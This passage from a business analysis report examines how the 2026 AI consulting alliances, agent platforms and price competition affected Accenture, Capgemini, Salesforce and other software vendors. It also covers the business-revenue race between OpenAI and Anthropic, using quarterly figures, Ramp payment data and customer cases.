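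Ode has disclosed more of its projects than DeployCo has. At Chamberlain Group, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, Ode's engineers work in groups of three on a "digital doorman" service that recognises familiar faces and reports deliveries. Chamberlain expects the business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030. Before the venture, it had projected at most $160 million. These are Chamberlain's own figures, and Blackstone is also an owner of Ode. At the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, Ode's engineers are mapping how auditors work so that agents can take over some steps.

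Anthropic aimed the venture at midsized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. Accenture is moving into the same market with Accenture Edge, a business it announced in June for companies with revenue between $300 million and $3 billion. Accenture estimated that these companies spend $240 billion a year on services Edge could provide. Ode's private equity backers give it a direct route to some of them.

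None of Ode's named backers is a consulting firm. Goldman Sachs is the only investor that Axios found behind both ventures. Favouring Claude would not solve the problem for a consultancy that distrusted DeployCo, because Anthropic now has engineers who do the same kind of work.

### Results at Accenture and Capgemini

Accenture's results help test the fear that AI companies, or AI itself, will take the consultants' business. Its fiscal year ends on 31 August, and its last two quarters gave investors very different impressions. The figures below come from Accenture's transcript for the earlier quarter and from AlphaSense's summary of the results call, *Accenture PLC Earnings*, for the later one. Bookings are the value of new contracts signed, and growth in local currency excludes exchange-rate effects.

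| | March–May 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $18.7 billion | $18.7 billion |
| Revenue growth in local currency | 3% | 7% |
| New bookings | $19.3 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Change in bookings on a year earlier, in dollars | −2% | +4% |
| Consulting bookings | $10.3 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Managed services bookings | $9.1 billion | $12.8 billion |

Investors reacted badly to the earlier quarter's results, which Accenture published on 18 June. Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, pointed to weak bookings, especially in managed services, and a narrower growth forecast. Capgemini's shares fell 8% in response, according to BFM Bourse's *Son grand rival Accenture s'effondre à Wall Street après des résultats décevants*. Sweet blamed the Middle East conflict, which she said had cost about $100 million in revenue, and the postponement of a couple of large managed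 services contracts to the next fiscal year.

On 1 October, Accenture reported revenue $300 million above the top of the range it forecast in June. Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*, reported that about 100 more clients had begun their first advanced AI work with the firm during the quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 400. Accenture's shares rose 15.8% that day to close at $212.30, according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*.

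Accenture's share buyback prices show how far confidence had fallen by summer. The company paid an average of $198.84 a share from March to May and $131.89 from June to August. The October closing price was 61% above the summer average and somewhat above the spring one, so the rise was mostly a recovery from the slump.

Accenture's work with AI companies is growing much faster than the firm as a whole. Bookings tied to eight newer AI and data suppliers more than tripled over the fiscal year, and revenue more than doubled. The eight include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini business and Palantir. Accenture gives no dollar amounts for the group and no separate figure for OpenAI, so the results don't show how much it has earned from the Frontier Alliance. The 400 new AI clients are less than 5% of its client base, and a client may start with a very small project.

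Some of the growth came from acquisitions. Accenture spent $4.9 billion on 17 of them during the year, a sum comparable to DeployCo's starting capital. It forecasts growth of 3% to 6% in local currency for the year to August 2027, of which acquisitions should supply 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Its existing business could therefore grow by about 0.5% to 4%.

Capgemini (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of €6.07 billion, up 11.7% at constant exchange rates, and raised its 2026 growth target to between 9% and 9.5%. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade*, credited demand for AI. But according to Telecompaper's *Capgemini upgrades FY revenue outlook again after solid Q3*, acquisitions account for five percentage points of that target, leaving growth of 4% to 4.5% in the rest of the business. New bookings rose only 3.4%, to €5.4 billion, and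 were smaller than the quarter's revenue. Revenue cannot outpace new bookings indefinitely, although one quarter proves little because a few large contracts can move the total.

These results rule out a collapse in demand for consultants during 2026. They cannot show whether DeployCo will take much of the consultants' work, because it was still choosing its first clients during the summer. If DeployCo had 500 engineers who each brought in $500,000 a year, its revenue would be $250 million, about 0.3% of Accenture's $74.2 billion. Even if all of that work came from Accenture, the loss would be too small to see in Accenture's accounts.

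### Prices, hiring and the strategy firms

Even without a new competitor, AI can reduce consultants' income by shortening the work they bill by the hour. A firm that charges $200 an hour for a 5,000-hour project earns $1 million, but only $700,000 if AI cuts the work to 3,500 hours. If the price is fixed at $1 million, the firm keeps the saving, at least until the client negotiates the next contract or a competitor offers to do the job for less.

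Accenture has moved a long way towards fixed prices, which now apply to more than 65% of its bookings, including contracts that tie payment to results. It reported lower prices in many parts of its business in the summer quarter, although prices had been broadly stable over the year. The lower prices are an early sign that clients are claiming part of the saving. Sweet said in June that changing how clients pay for services they have bought for years takes a long time, and that new kinds of service are easier to price differently. Accenture has been buying software and data businesses partly because their income does not depend on how many people they employ.

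Accenture's staff grew from about 798,000 in June to 814,000 at the end of August, and the company plans to add people in every market in the coming year, though fewer than in the past year. Sweet said AI had helped raise revenue per employee. She argues that the new work AI brings is worth more to Accenture than the work it saves. The 2026 figures are consistent with that, but it may not stay true because of the lower prices.

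Accenture has also adopted some of the AI companies' methods. It is training what it calls reinvention deployed engineers, who work inside a client's business and whose fees depend on the client's results. 田熊 (2026) reported in *コンサルティング会社のAIへの対応は?!!* that Accenture sees forward deployed engineers as aiming to get AI into use, and reinvention deployed engineers as having the broader aim of increasing the value of the client's company. 田熊, a former Accenture consultant, thought their work was close to what Accenture's consultants had always done on clients' premises.

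McKinsey and BCG are private partnerships and do not publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot test them in the same way. No reliable figures are available for changes in their fees or hiring during 2026. McKinsey's agreement with Google to link some commercial terms to results suggests its pricing is moving in the same direction as Accenture's. 田熊 also reported that McKinsey had appointed more than 20 senior consultants to a new rank, "distinguished partner", for clients who want deeper expertise in AI and other subjects.

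The two strategy firms may be more exposed than the integrators. They have no managed services business on the scale of Accenture's, and DeployCo's projects begin with the diagnosis that strategy firms would otherwise sell. Consultants expect AI to take over much of the analysis behind such advice. In interviews with Japanese business publications, which 田熊 summarised, Sweet said that AI would first replace consultants who only prepare and hand over slides. The head of Deloitte's Japanese group expected the consulting market to peak around 2030. The head of PwC's consulting business in Japan was more optimistic and planned to increase its staff by 5% to 10% in fiscal 2027.

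The head of KPMG's consulting business in Japan expected AI to replace the research and much of the thinking in a project. He thought consultants would still be needed to get an organisation to act, because that depends on the trust of a few key people. OpenAI gave McKinsey and BCG a similar role in the alliances. But this work needs fewer junior consultants than research does, and he worried that juniors would have less chance to gain the experience that trust depends on.

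## Do the alliances threaten business-software vendors?

Frontier could also take business from vendors whose software the consulting firms already install. Microsoft, Workday, ServiceNow and Salesforce depend on the large consulting firms for sales and installation. Kahn argued in February that the alliances could hurt these vendors because the same firms would now promote a different platform, and he expected tension between the two groups.

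Most of these vendors' products are software as a service (SaaS), which companies rent and use over the internet. Salesforce is best known for customer databases, Workday for personnel records and ServiceNow for handling internal requests, such as repairs to a broken laptop. An agent on Frontier can work in all of these applications for an employee, so the employee doesn't have to open them. Kahn also reported a more drastic fear among investors, that companies would use coding agents to write their own software instead of renting it.

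### How an agent platform could reduce a vendor's income

SaaS vendors usually charge for each employee who has an account, or "seat". Goldman pointed out that this fee could lose its justification if agents handled sales work without anyone logging in to Salesforce.

Suppose a company pays for 1,000 sales accounts at $100 a month each, or $1.2 million a year. It then has agents update the records and prepare quotes, and most of its salespeople ask ChatGPT for what they need. At renewal, the company keeps accounts only for the 400 people who still use the application every day. The vendor's income from this customer falls to $480,000 a year, although the database holds as many customer records as before and the agents use it constantly.

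The vendor could instead charge for each action the agents take. If they take three million actions a year, it would need to charge 24 cents per action to recover the lost $720,000. But a competitor might offer the company a similar database for 10 cents per action. Switching used to mean retraining the 1,000 people who knew the vendor's screens, but most of them now see only ChatGPT and might not notice the change. The vendor may therefore have to match the lower price.

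| Hypothetical annual figures | Before agents | With agents, no charge for their use | With agents, 10 cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee accounts | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Income from accounts | $1,200,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Income from agents' actions | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Vendor's total income | $1,200,000 | $480,000 | $780,000 |

OpenAI, by contrast, could raise its own prices with less risk of losing the customer once the salespeople depend on its agents.

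### The fall in software shares

When OpenAI announced the alliances on 23 February, software shares had been falling since 28 January. On 30 January, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork to jobs such as sales and marketing. In early February, technology companies lost $300 billion in value in a single trading session, according to Fortune (2026). By then ServiceNow's shares had fallen 28% since the start of the year and Salesforce's almost 26%, according to a CNBC article in the records of the Oregon Legislature.

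OpenAI introduced Frontier on 5 February, the seventh trading day of a slide in software stocks. Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters that the S&P 500 software and services index fell 4.6% that day, bringing its losses since 28 January to about $1 trillion. Frontier may have contributed to that day's fall, but the only AI product they mentioned was Anthropic's legal plugin. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) reports that shares in many leading software companies had fallen by 20% to 40% within a few weeks, although most of the companies had met or beaten forecasts for revenue and earnings. Investors were worried about future years, not about customers who had already left.

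Shares fell again on the day of the alliances. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, attributed the drop to a small research firm's imagined account of an AI-driven slump in 2028, a warning from the author Nassim Taleb about software bankruptcies, and a blog post by Anthropic. The post described how Claude Code could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. IBM's shares lost 13%, their worst day since 2000. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) also cited new American tariffs. Neither article mentioned the alliances. Accenture, which modernises COBOL programs for clients, lost 6% on the day it announced its new partnership with OpenAI.

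*Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that SaaS shares rose the next day, when Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect directly to products from Salesforce, Intuit and others, but did not recover their earlier losses. The software index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its late-January level. Jose (2026) reported in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that by 6 October the index had recovered completely and was up 5% for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, and partnerships with AI companies had also reassured investors.

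But the index overstates how well the SaaS vendors have done, because it also covers security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares more than doubled in 2026 as customers spent more on protection against AI-assisted attacks. One strategist told Jose that the real test for software companies could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be available to run coding agents.

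The alliances cannot have caused the losses of January and early February. They may have added to the decline between 23 February and April, but market reports from 23 February show no sign of this.

### Why companies may keep their vendors

OpenAI's answer to the vendors is that customers can keep the systems they have. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters at Frontier's launch that the platform could even help software companies reach large customers, according to Goldman. OpenAI had good reason to reassure the vendors, since its agents need access to the data in their products. But customers who keep their systems may still pay less for them. In the hypothetical example, the company keeps its sales database and the vendor still loses more than a third of its income.

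The vendors' databases are hard to do without because they are systems of record, which a company treats as authoritative for facts such as what a customer has paid. Agents need such a system at least as much as people do. If one agent refunds the customer who paid twice for her shoes and another works from an old copy of the accounts, the second may refund her again. The vendors' software also contains approval rules and access rights built up over years. A coding agent can write a replacement cheaply, but the company then has to secure it, maintain it and satisfy its auditors. The in-house software that McKinsey's respondents reported building could be as little as a single feature, far less than a whole customer database.

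Most vendors also sell their own agents. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* noted that few vendors lacked a tool for building agents, and described their relationship with OpenAI as "co-opetition", a mix of cooperation and competition. Salesforce has Agentforce, and Microsoft has Copilot. According to Goldman, these companies are betting that customers will prefer agents inside the system that holds the data to a general agent that works across every system.

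That bet looks sound for work that stays within one application. It is weaker for a customer complaint that involves customer records, billing and warehouse software, which may come from three vendors. Simo said that when she ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, her teams spent months installing AI tools that each did one job and could not work together.

A vendor can also restrict access to the data it holds or charge for it. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its messaging service, to stop outside applications from keeping long-term copies or indexes of customers' messages, according to Reuters' *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). The change affected Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a company's systems. Reuters' *Salesforce Raises Prices On Apps That Tap Its Data* (2025) relayed a report that Salesforce was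 also charging more for such access. These powers are limited because the messages and records belong to customers, who may object to paying twice to use them. Still, they give a vendor some bargaining power when customers adopt OpenAI's agents.

### What Salesforce and other vendors did later in 2026

On 2 December, Salesforce and OpenAI announced ChatGPTforce, which lets employees use Salesforce in ChatGPT. A salesperson can ask aloud for a client briefing before a meeting, change a quote or send it for approval. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that keep working between conversations, can monitor an important account and update the briefing if a support problem gets worse. A company's Salesforce permissions and approvals still apply. Salesforce (2026) called its software "the infrastructure powering every action".

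Salesforce has thus accepted much of what investors feared in February, that employees would work in another company's product. It has tried to avoid depending on OpenAI by offering similar connections to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, so a customer can switch from ChatGPT to Claude and still use Salesforce through it. Salesforce and OpenAI also buy from each other. OpenAI said that Salesforce would build more products with OpenAI's models and make more use of ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI's sales team uses Salesforce.

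Salesforce published its results for August to October on the same day. Revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion, but Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reported that $470 million came from Informatica, a data company it had acquired. If the previous year's figure included no Informatica revenue, the rest of the business grew between 8% and 9%. Salesforce forecast total growth of 8% to 10% for the following quarter, less than analysts expected, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026).

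Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable". Revenue growth of 8% is hard to reconcile with mass cancellations, but it is too early to draw a conclusion from revenue. Benioff also said Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of every kind. A company that signed for three years in 2025 cannot drop unused seats until 2028.

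Salesforce's AI business is growing but is still a small part of the company. Its agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Agentforce and Data 360, a product that combines customer data, together had annual recurring revenue of about $3.9 billion, roughly 8% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the year. Salesforce is also buying other companies' agents. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin during the quarter and soon afterwards agreed to buy Cresta for $2.7 billion. Both automate customer service, as OpenAI's Presence is designed to do.

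Dataconomy reported that ServiceNow had signed an agreement with OpenAI before the alliances, and Jose listed it with Salesforce among the companies whose strong earnings lifted the sector. Other vendors are changing how they charge. Atlassian and HubSpot were the latest to move away from flat fees for AI, according to an April headline in The Information. A vendor that charges by usage can earn more as agents do more, which would offset some of the loss in the hypothetical example.

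Microsoft is in a stronger position than the other vendors because it sells a platform for supervising agents as well as the applications the agents use. It also earns money when Frontier runs on its cloud.

### KPMG's "headless" software

KPMG, which is not one of the four Frontier Alliance firms, has gone furthest in describing software that employees rarely see. On 21 July KPMG (2026) announced an alliance with OpenAI in which AI becomes the "system of engagement", where people work, while existing applications remain the systems of record. KPMG calls this "headless" software. Chad Seiler, who leads its American technology practice, told Lichtenberg (2026) that the term means separating the experience of work from the screens and modules underneath. He expects people will eventually talk to their systems more than they type.

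OpenAI is the first customer. It hired KPMG to build a platform that uses agents to connect its supply chain, order fulfilment and finance. KPMG's engineers work beside OpenAI's teams and take OpenAI's certification for forward deployed engineers. KPMG can use the project to persuade other clients, but neither company has published results. OpenAI is also more skilled with agents than an ordinary manufacturer and has more reason to want the project to succeed.

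Two KPMG executives wrote the day before the announcement that established SaaS "isn't going away" and that its user interface was changing. KPMG is also a software vendor. It rents KRIS Connected, a set of applications, to state and local governments, and plans to modernise it with OpenAI's technology. The forecast suits KPMG because it earns fees from connecting old systems to new agents, and a client that threw out its old systems would need less of this work.

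Twelve days before the OpenAI alliance, KPMG agreed to use Microsoft's Agent 365 to manage agents for itself and its clients, and to give Copilot to all its staff (KPMG, 2026). Frontier does much the same job as Agent 365. KPMG therefore promotes OpenAI as the place where employees work, but manages agents with software from Microsoft, one of the threatened vendors. Kahn's prediction that consultants would promote an alternative has proved only half right, at least for Microsoft.

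### What it would cost a customer to leave

A company that puts one agent platform on top of all its software may replace its dependence on Salesforce with dependence on OpenAI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has warned that an agent could become the main store of a company's unwritten knowledge. He compared it to a coworker "that you can't fire" without every team losing know-how. OpenAI advertises the same feature as a benefit, saying that Frontier builds "durable institutional memory" (OpenAI).

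No public figures exist for the cost of leaving Frontier, so this estimate is rough and hypothetical. If a company runs 40 agents and an engineer needs six weeks to rebuild each one elsewhere, reconnect it and test it on difficult cases, the move would take 240 weeks, or about five years of one engineer's time. At $200,000 a year, that would cost around $1 million. The company would also have to pay for both platforms during the change. A large company could afford this, but it would find it harder to replace what the agents had learned and nobody had written down, such as which payment provider shows a charge twice for a day.

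Seiler told Lichtenberg that he expects few large clients to rely on a single AI developer, and that some already use cheaper Chinese open-source models for simple tasks. Using several models helps with price and reliability but does little to reduce dependence on Frontier. If Frontier manages all the agents, their memories and permissions stay on Frontier whichever company's models they use.

The Slack dispute shows what can happen to a customer that leaves the terms to its supplier. According to the National Law Review, companies that had built their own AI systems on years of Slack messages had to redesign them or switch to Salesforce-approved connections, unless their contracts limited Salesforce's right to change the terms. A Frontier customer could ask for a similar limit, along with the right to export its agents' memories, logs and tests in a format other platforms can read. It will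 get better terms before it signs than after two years of use. It could also have its staff write down the rules that agents learn and keep the test cases on its own systems. The consultants who install Frontier could do this work at the start, although a firm that earns credit with OpenAI for each sale has little reason to suggest it.

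## Did business customers move towards OpenAI during 2026?

Some of Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled between the second quarter and the third. But Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the spring and stayed well ahead in total revenue. Very little evidence connects OpenAI's recovery with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture or Capgemini.

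### How many businesses paid each company

The most regular measure comes from Ramp, whose payment records show which AI companies its business customers paid each month. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) says OpenAI's share had been level since late 2025, while Anthropic's accelerated sharply in early 2026. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) puts Anthropic slightly ahead by May. The October figures below come from Ramp's November update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The September figures are calculated from the monthly changes given there.

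| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% | 2 points |
| July | Almost 44% | About 40% | About 4 points |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 points |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 points |

OpenAI's share in Ramp's data stayed near 40% from July to October, even though its business revenue was growing rapidly. Most of that growth must have come from customers who spent more, or from companies outside the data.

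The two shares overlap because a business can pay both suppliers. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product, but the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI, and at least 70% of OpenAI's customers. A business that pays both can move most of its work from Claude to OpenAI's models without changing either share, as long as it still pays Anthropic something.

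Spending is a better guide to whether business customers moved towards OpenAI. In October, businesses' spending on tokens grew 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. The difference is small and covers a single month.

Ramp's sample contains more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them technology companies. Kitson noted that it leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems, such as American Express. According to FRED Blog, it also does not reflect free tools or AI features inside other software. If a large insurer bought OpenAI's models through its cloud provider, Ramp might record the payment as going to Amazon. The alliances target large companies, and many of Capgemini's clients are in Europe, so the consulting firms could have won OpenAI dozens of large customers without changing Ramp's figures.

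Kharazian found that 1% of businesses in the sample provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from it. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and they spend a median of $10,200 per employee each month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business in the sample. Spending has grown slowly outside those sectors, so the adoption gap that OpenAI described in February had not closed for Ramp's typical customer.

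### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic passed it in the second quarter, with $11.5 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The third-quarter figures and growth rates below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The first-quarter amounts are estimates, worked backwards from each company's second-quarter growth.

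| 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | About $5.7 billion | | About $4.7 billion | |
| April–June | $6.7 billion | 18% | $11.5 billion | 144% |
| July–September | $10 billion | Almost 50% | $17 billion | 47% |

OpenAI's growth rate recovered in the summer while Anthropic's fell, and by the third quarter the two were growing equally fast. Because Anthropic started from a higher level, it still added more, about $5.4 billion compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion. Anthropic's lead widened from about $5 billion a quarter to $7 billion.

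Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and reached a value of around $2 trillion that day, according to *Anthropic IPO Caps A Breakout Year For Its Claude Partner Network* (Millward, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and its figures come from a call with investors on 10 November, documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, and an interview with its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

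The filing also shows how much Anthropic depends on large customers. Sacra, a research company, reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and together provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or stop their spending at any time, according to an earlier, confidential version of the filing reported in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasted this freedom with Anthropic's own long commitments to pay for computing power. A rival with a good enough model and a lower price can therefore take a large account from Anthropic within days.

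In October, OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, with most of the growth coming from businesses, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). People familiar with Anthropic's plans had told Reuters to expect $100 billion for Anthropic.

### Why reports put OpenAI at both $70 billion and $50 billion

OpenAI's forecast for December was confusing because news outlets had already reported the same number for September. On 29 September, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion, although OpenAI's sales had not fallen by $20 billion in between.

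Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed the gap to how OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service and the cloud company keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and $16 as an expense. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which in this example would be $84. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

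The cloud companies' cut alone cannot explain a $20 billion gap. If they kept 16%, roughly what Anthropic paid in 2025, they would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year. If the estimate was accurate, it must have included sales from which OpenAI records little or no revenue. These were most likely Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, because OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from them around April, when the two companies changed their agreement.

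The estimate may also have been a mistake. According to Dina, The Information traced it to a single investor, who had heard Friar say that annualised revenue grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Bloomberg and The Information had earlier reported more than $40 billion for mid-August, a figure that still included the old Azure income. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, so the investor may have applied the growth rate to the wrong starting point. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

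The lower figure fits OpenAI's quarterly results. If annualised revenue grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it would have started the quarter at about $29 billion. The average of those two figures is roughly $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, which is what OpenAI reported.

Anthropic would remain ahead if both companies deducted their partners' cut. Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 17% of its revenue for those six months. Deducting 17% from its third-quarter revenue leaves about $14 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Counting all partner sales in full could bring the two companies' revenues much closer, but only if the $70 billion estimate was right.

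### Did business revenue really double?

On 10 November Friar said OpenAI's business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and now made up half of the total. The Wall Street Journal first reported her remarks, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). She also said consumer revenue had grown 20%.

These statements imply that businesses provided about 37% of revenue in the second quarter. Half of $10 billion is $5 billion, so business revenue in the second quarter was about $2.5 billion, out of a total of $6.7 billion. Consumers provided the other $4.2 billion. An increase from $4.2 billion to $5 billion is about 19%, which is consistent with the 20% that Friar gave.

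These figures agree less well with what OpenAI said in the spring. On 8 April Dresser wrote that businesses made up "more than 40%" of revenue and were on track to match consumers by the end of the year. If both statements are right, the business share fell by at least three percentage points in the second quarter and then rose by thirteen in the third.

Rounding could account for the dip. If businesses provided 52% of third-quarter revenue and their spending had grown by 90%, Friar could fairly have called this "half" and "doubled". Business revenue would then have been $5.2 billion in the third quarter and $2.7 billion in the second, or 41% of the second-quarter total. This explanation works only if rounding both figures lowered the estimate for the second quarter.

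The end of the Azure payments is another possible reason. OpenAI probably counted them as business revenue, since Azure's customers are mostly companies. For example, if $300 million of $2.3 billion in first-quarter business revenue came through Azure, the other $2 billion could have grown by 25%, to $2.5 billion, while the business share still fell from 40% to 37%. OpenAI has not published how much it actually received through Azure.

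The two executives may also have measured different things. Dresser's figure could describe the month of March, while Friar's covers a full quarter. Dresser did not define business revenue, so the figure may or may not include personal ChatGPT subscriptions that employees pay for and use at work, or freelance programmers' payments for Codex.

Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI reached its target of an equal split a few months early. But the timing makes it harder to credit the alliances. In April to June, the first full quarter after they were announced, business revenue seems to have grown very little, from at least $2.3 billion to about $2.5 billion, while Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. Large consulting projects take longer than a quarter to produce much use of a model, so the slow growth does not prove that the alliances failed. Still, they did nothing visible to stop Anthropic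 from overtaking OpenAI.

### Models, Codex, discounts and engineers

OpenAI released better models, cut its prices and promoted its agents at about the same time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, credited all three for the recovery. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* mentioned newer models and products for businesses.

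Customers' accounts help to separate these causes. The most detailed come from a report by The Information on 24 October, which 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单* (2026) summarised in Chinese. Replit, whose product lets people build software with AI, had bought most of its AI from Anthropic and intended to continue. Anthropic asked it to commit to more spending to keep its existing discount. OpenAI offered a discount of more than 30%, and Replit moved most of its spending to OpenAI under a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit changed the necessary code within hours and adjusted its product within days, less time than it had spent negotiating with Anthropic.

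At Rippling, which makes software for personnel departments, the change was gradual. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of several hundred engineers and OpenAI's did 16%. By late October, Anthropic's share had fallen to 18% and OpenAI's had risen to 52%. The engineers used both suppliers throughout, so Ramp's monthly count would have missed this shift even if it had covered them. The summary mentions no discount for Rippling, so its case is better evidence than Replit's that developers had come to prefer OpenAI's tools.

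OpenAI offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off the models it uses to develop its own products if it adopted Codex and gave up competing tools such as Claude Code. DataCamp's chief executive, Jonathan Cornelissen, expected costs to fall by 80% to 90%, because OpenAI's list prices were already lower than Anthropic's. DataCamp had not yet decided whether to accept. Offers like this make it hard to tell how much the discount, rather than Codex itself, attracts customers.

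Atomicwork, which automates IT support, began training new engineers on Codex after it received free credits from OpenAI and Khosla Ventures, an investor in OpenAI. It expected to spend almost $300,000 on Codex, up from next to nothing the year before, and about $2 million on Claude Code over the same period.

OpenAI also used discounts to keep customers. When an American bank considered giving some of its work to Claude, OpenAI let it double its ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same $40,000 a year, and the bank stayed. That came to $6.67 per account each month, compared with a usual price of more than $20. The bank's marketing staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements and its personnel staff used it to write job descriptions, simple work that didn't need a systems integrator.

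The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported in September that both companies give discounts, but that Anthropic took a hard line once customers had used up the tokens they had bought. Anthropic could do this while developers clearly preferred Claude. By 27 October the two companies' models were nearly level. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of realistic programming work, Claude scored 46% and GPT-6 Astra 42%.

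With scores this close, OpenAI probably attracted customers through a combination of price and quality. Its best model was still slightly behind on both tests, so quality alone gave an Anthropic customer little reason to leave. A 30% discount on a much weaker model would not have persuaded Replit either. According to Kitson, Kharazian suggested in August that customers also disliked the cost of Anthropic's high-end Fable model and its legal requirements on data storage. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days.

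Because of discounts, revenue also understates how much customers' use of OpenAI grew. A customer that gets 30% off and whose bill stays the same is using 43% more tokens, and if its bill doubles, it is using almost three times as many. OpenAI pays for the computing behind those tokens, and its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. The loss shrank relative to revenue, but OpenAI was still spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

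Customers that OpenAI won with lower prices can leave when a competitor cuts its own. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September at prices 20% below those of Opus 5. Within weeks, Anthropic regained first place in spending on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. In the week or so before The Information's October report, OpenRouter's customers spent about twice as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is adding to the pressure on prices. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

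There is less evidence that engineering help moved customers to OpenAI. A start-up backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz shared a Slack channel with OpenAI's engineers and salespeople, who helped it solve problems with Codex. Its channel with Anthropic had salespeople but no engineers. The engineers probably made Codex easier to adopt, but the start-up did not say it moved its spending because of them. Like the engineer who improved BBVA's credit tool, they worked for OpenAI rather than a consulting firm.

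### What the partners contributed

None of these customers is known to have used a consulting firm. Most are technology companies with their own skilled programmers, and Replit needed only hours to switch. They differ greatly from the insurers and manufacturers that OpenAI hoped to reach through McKinsey and Accenture.

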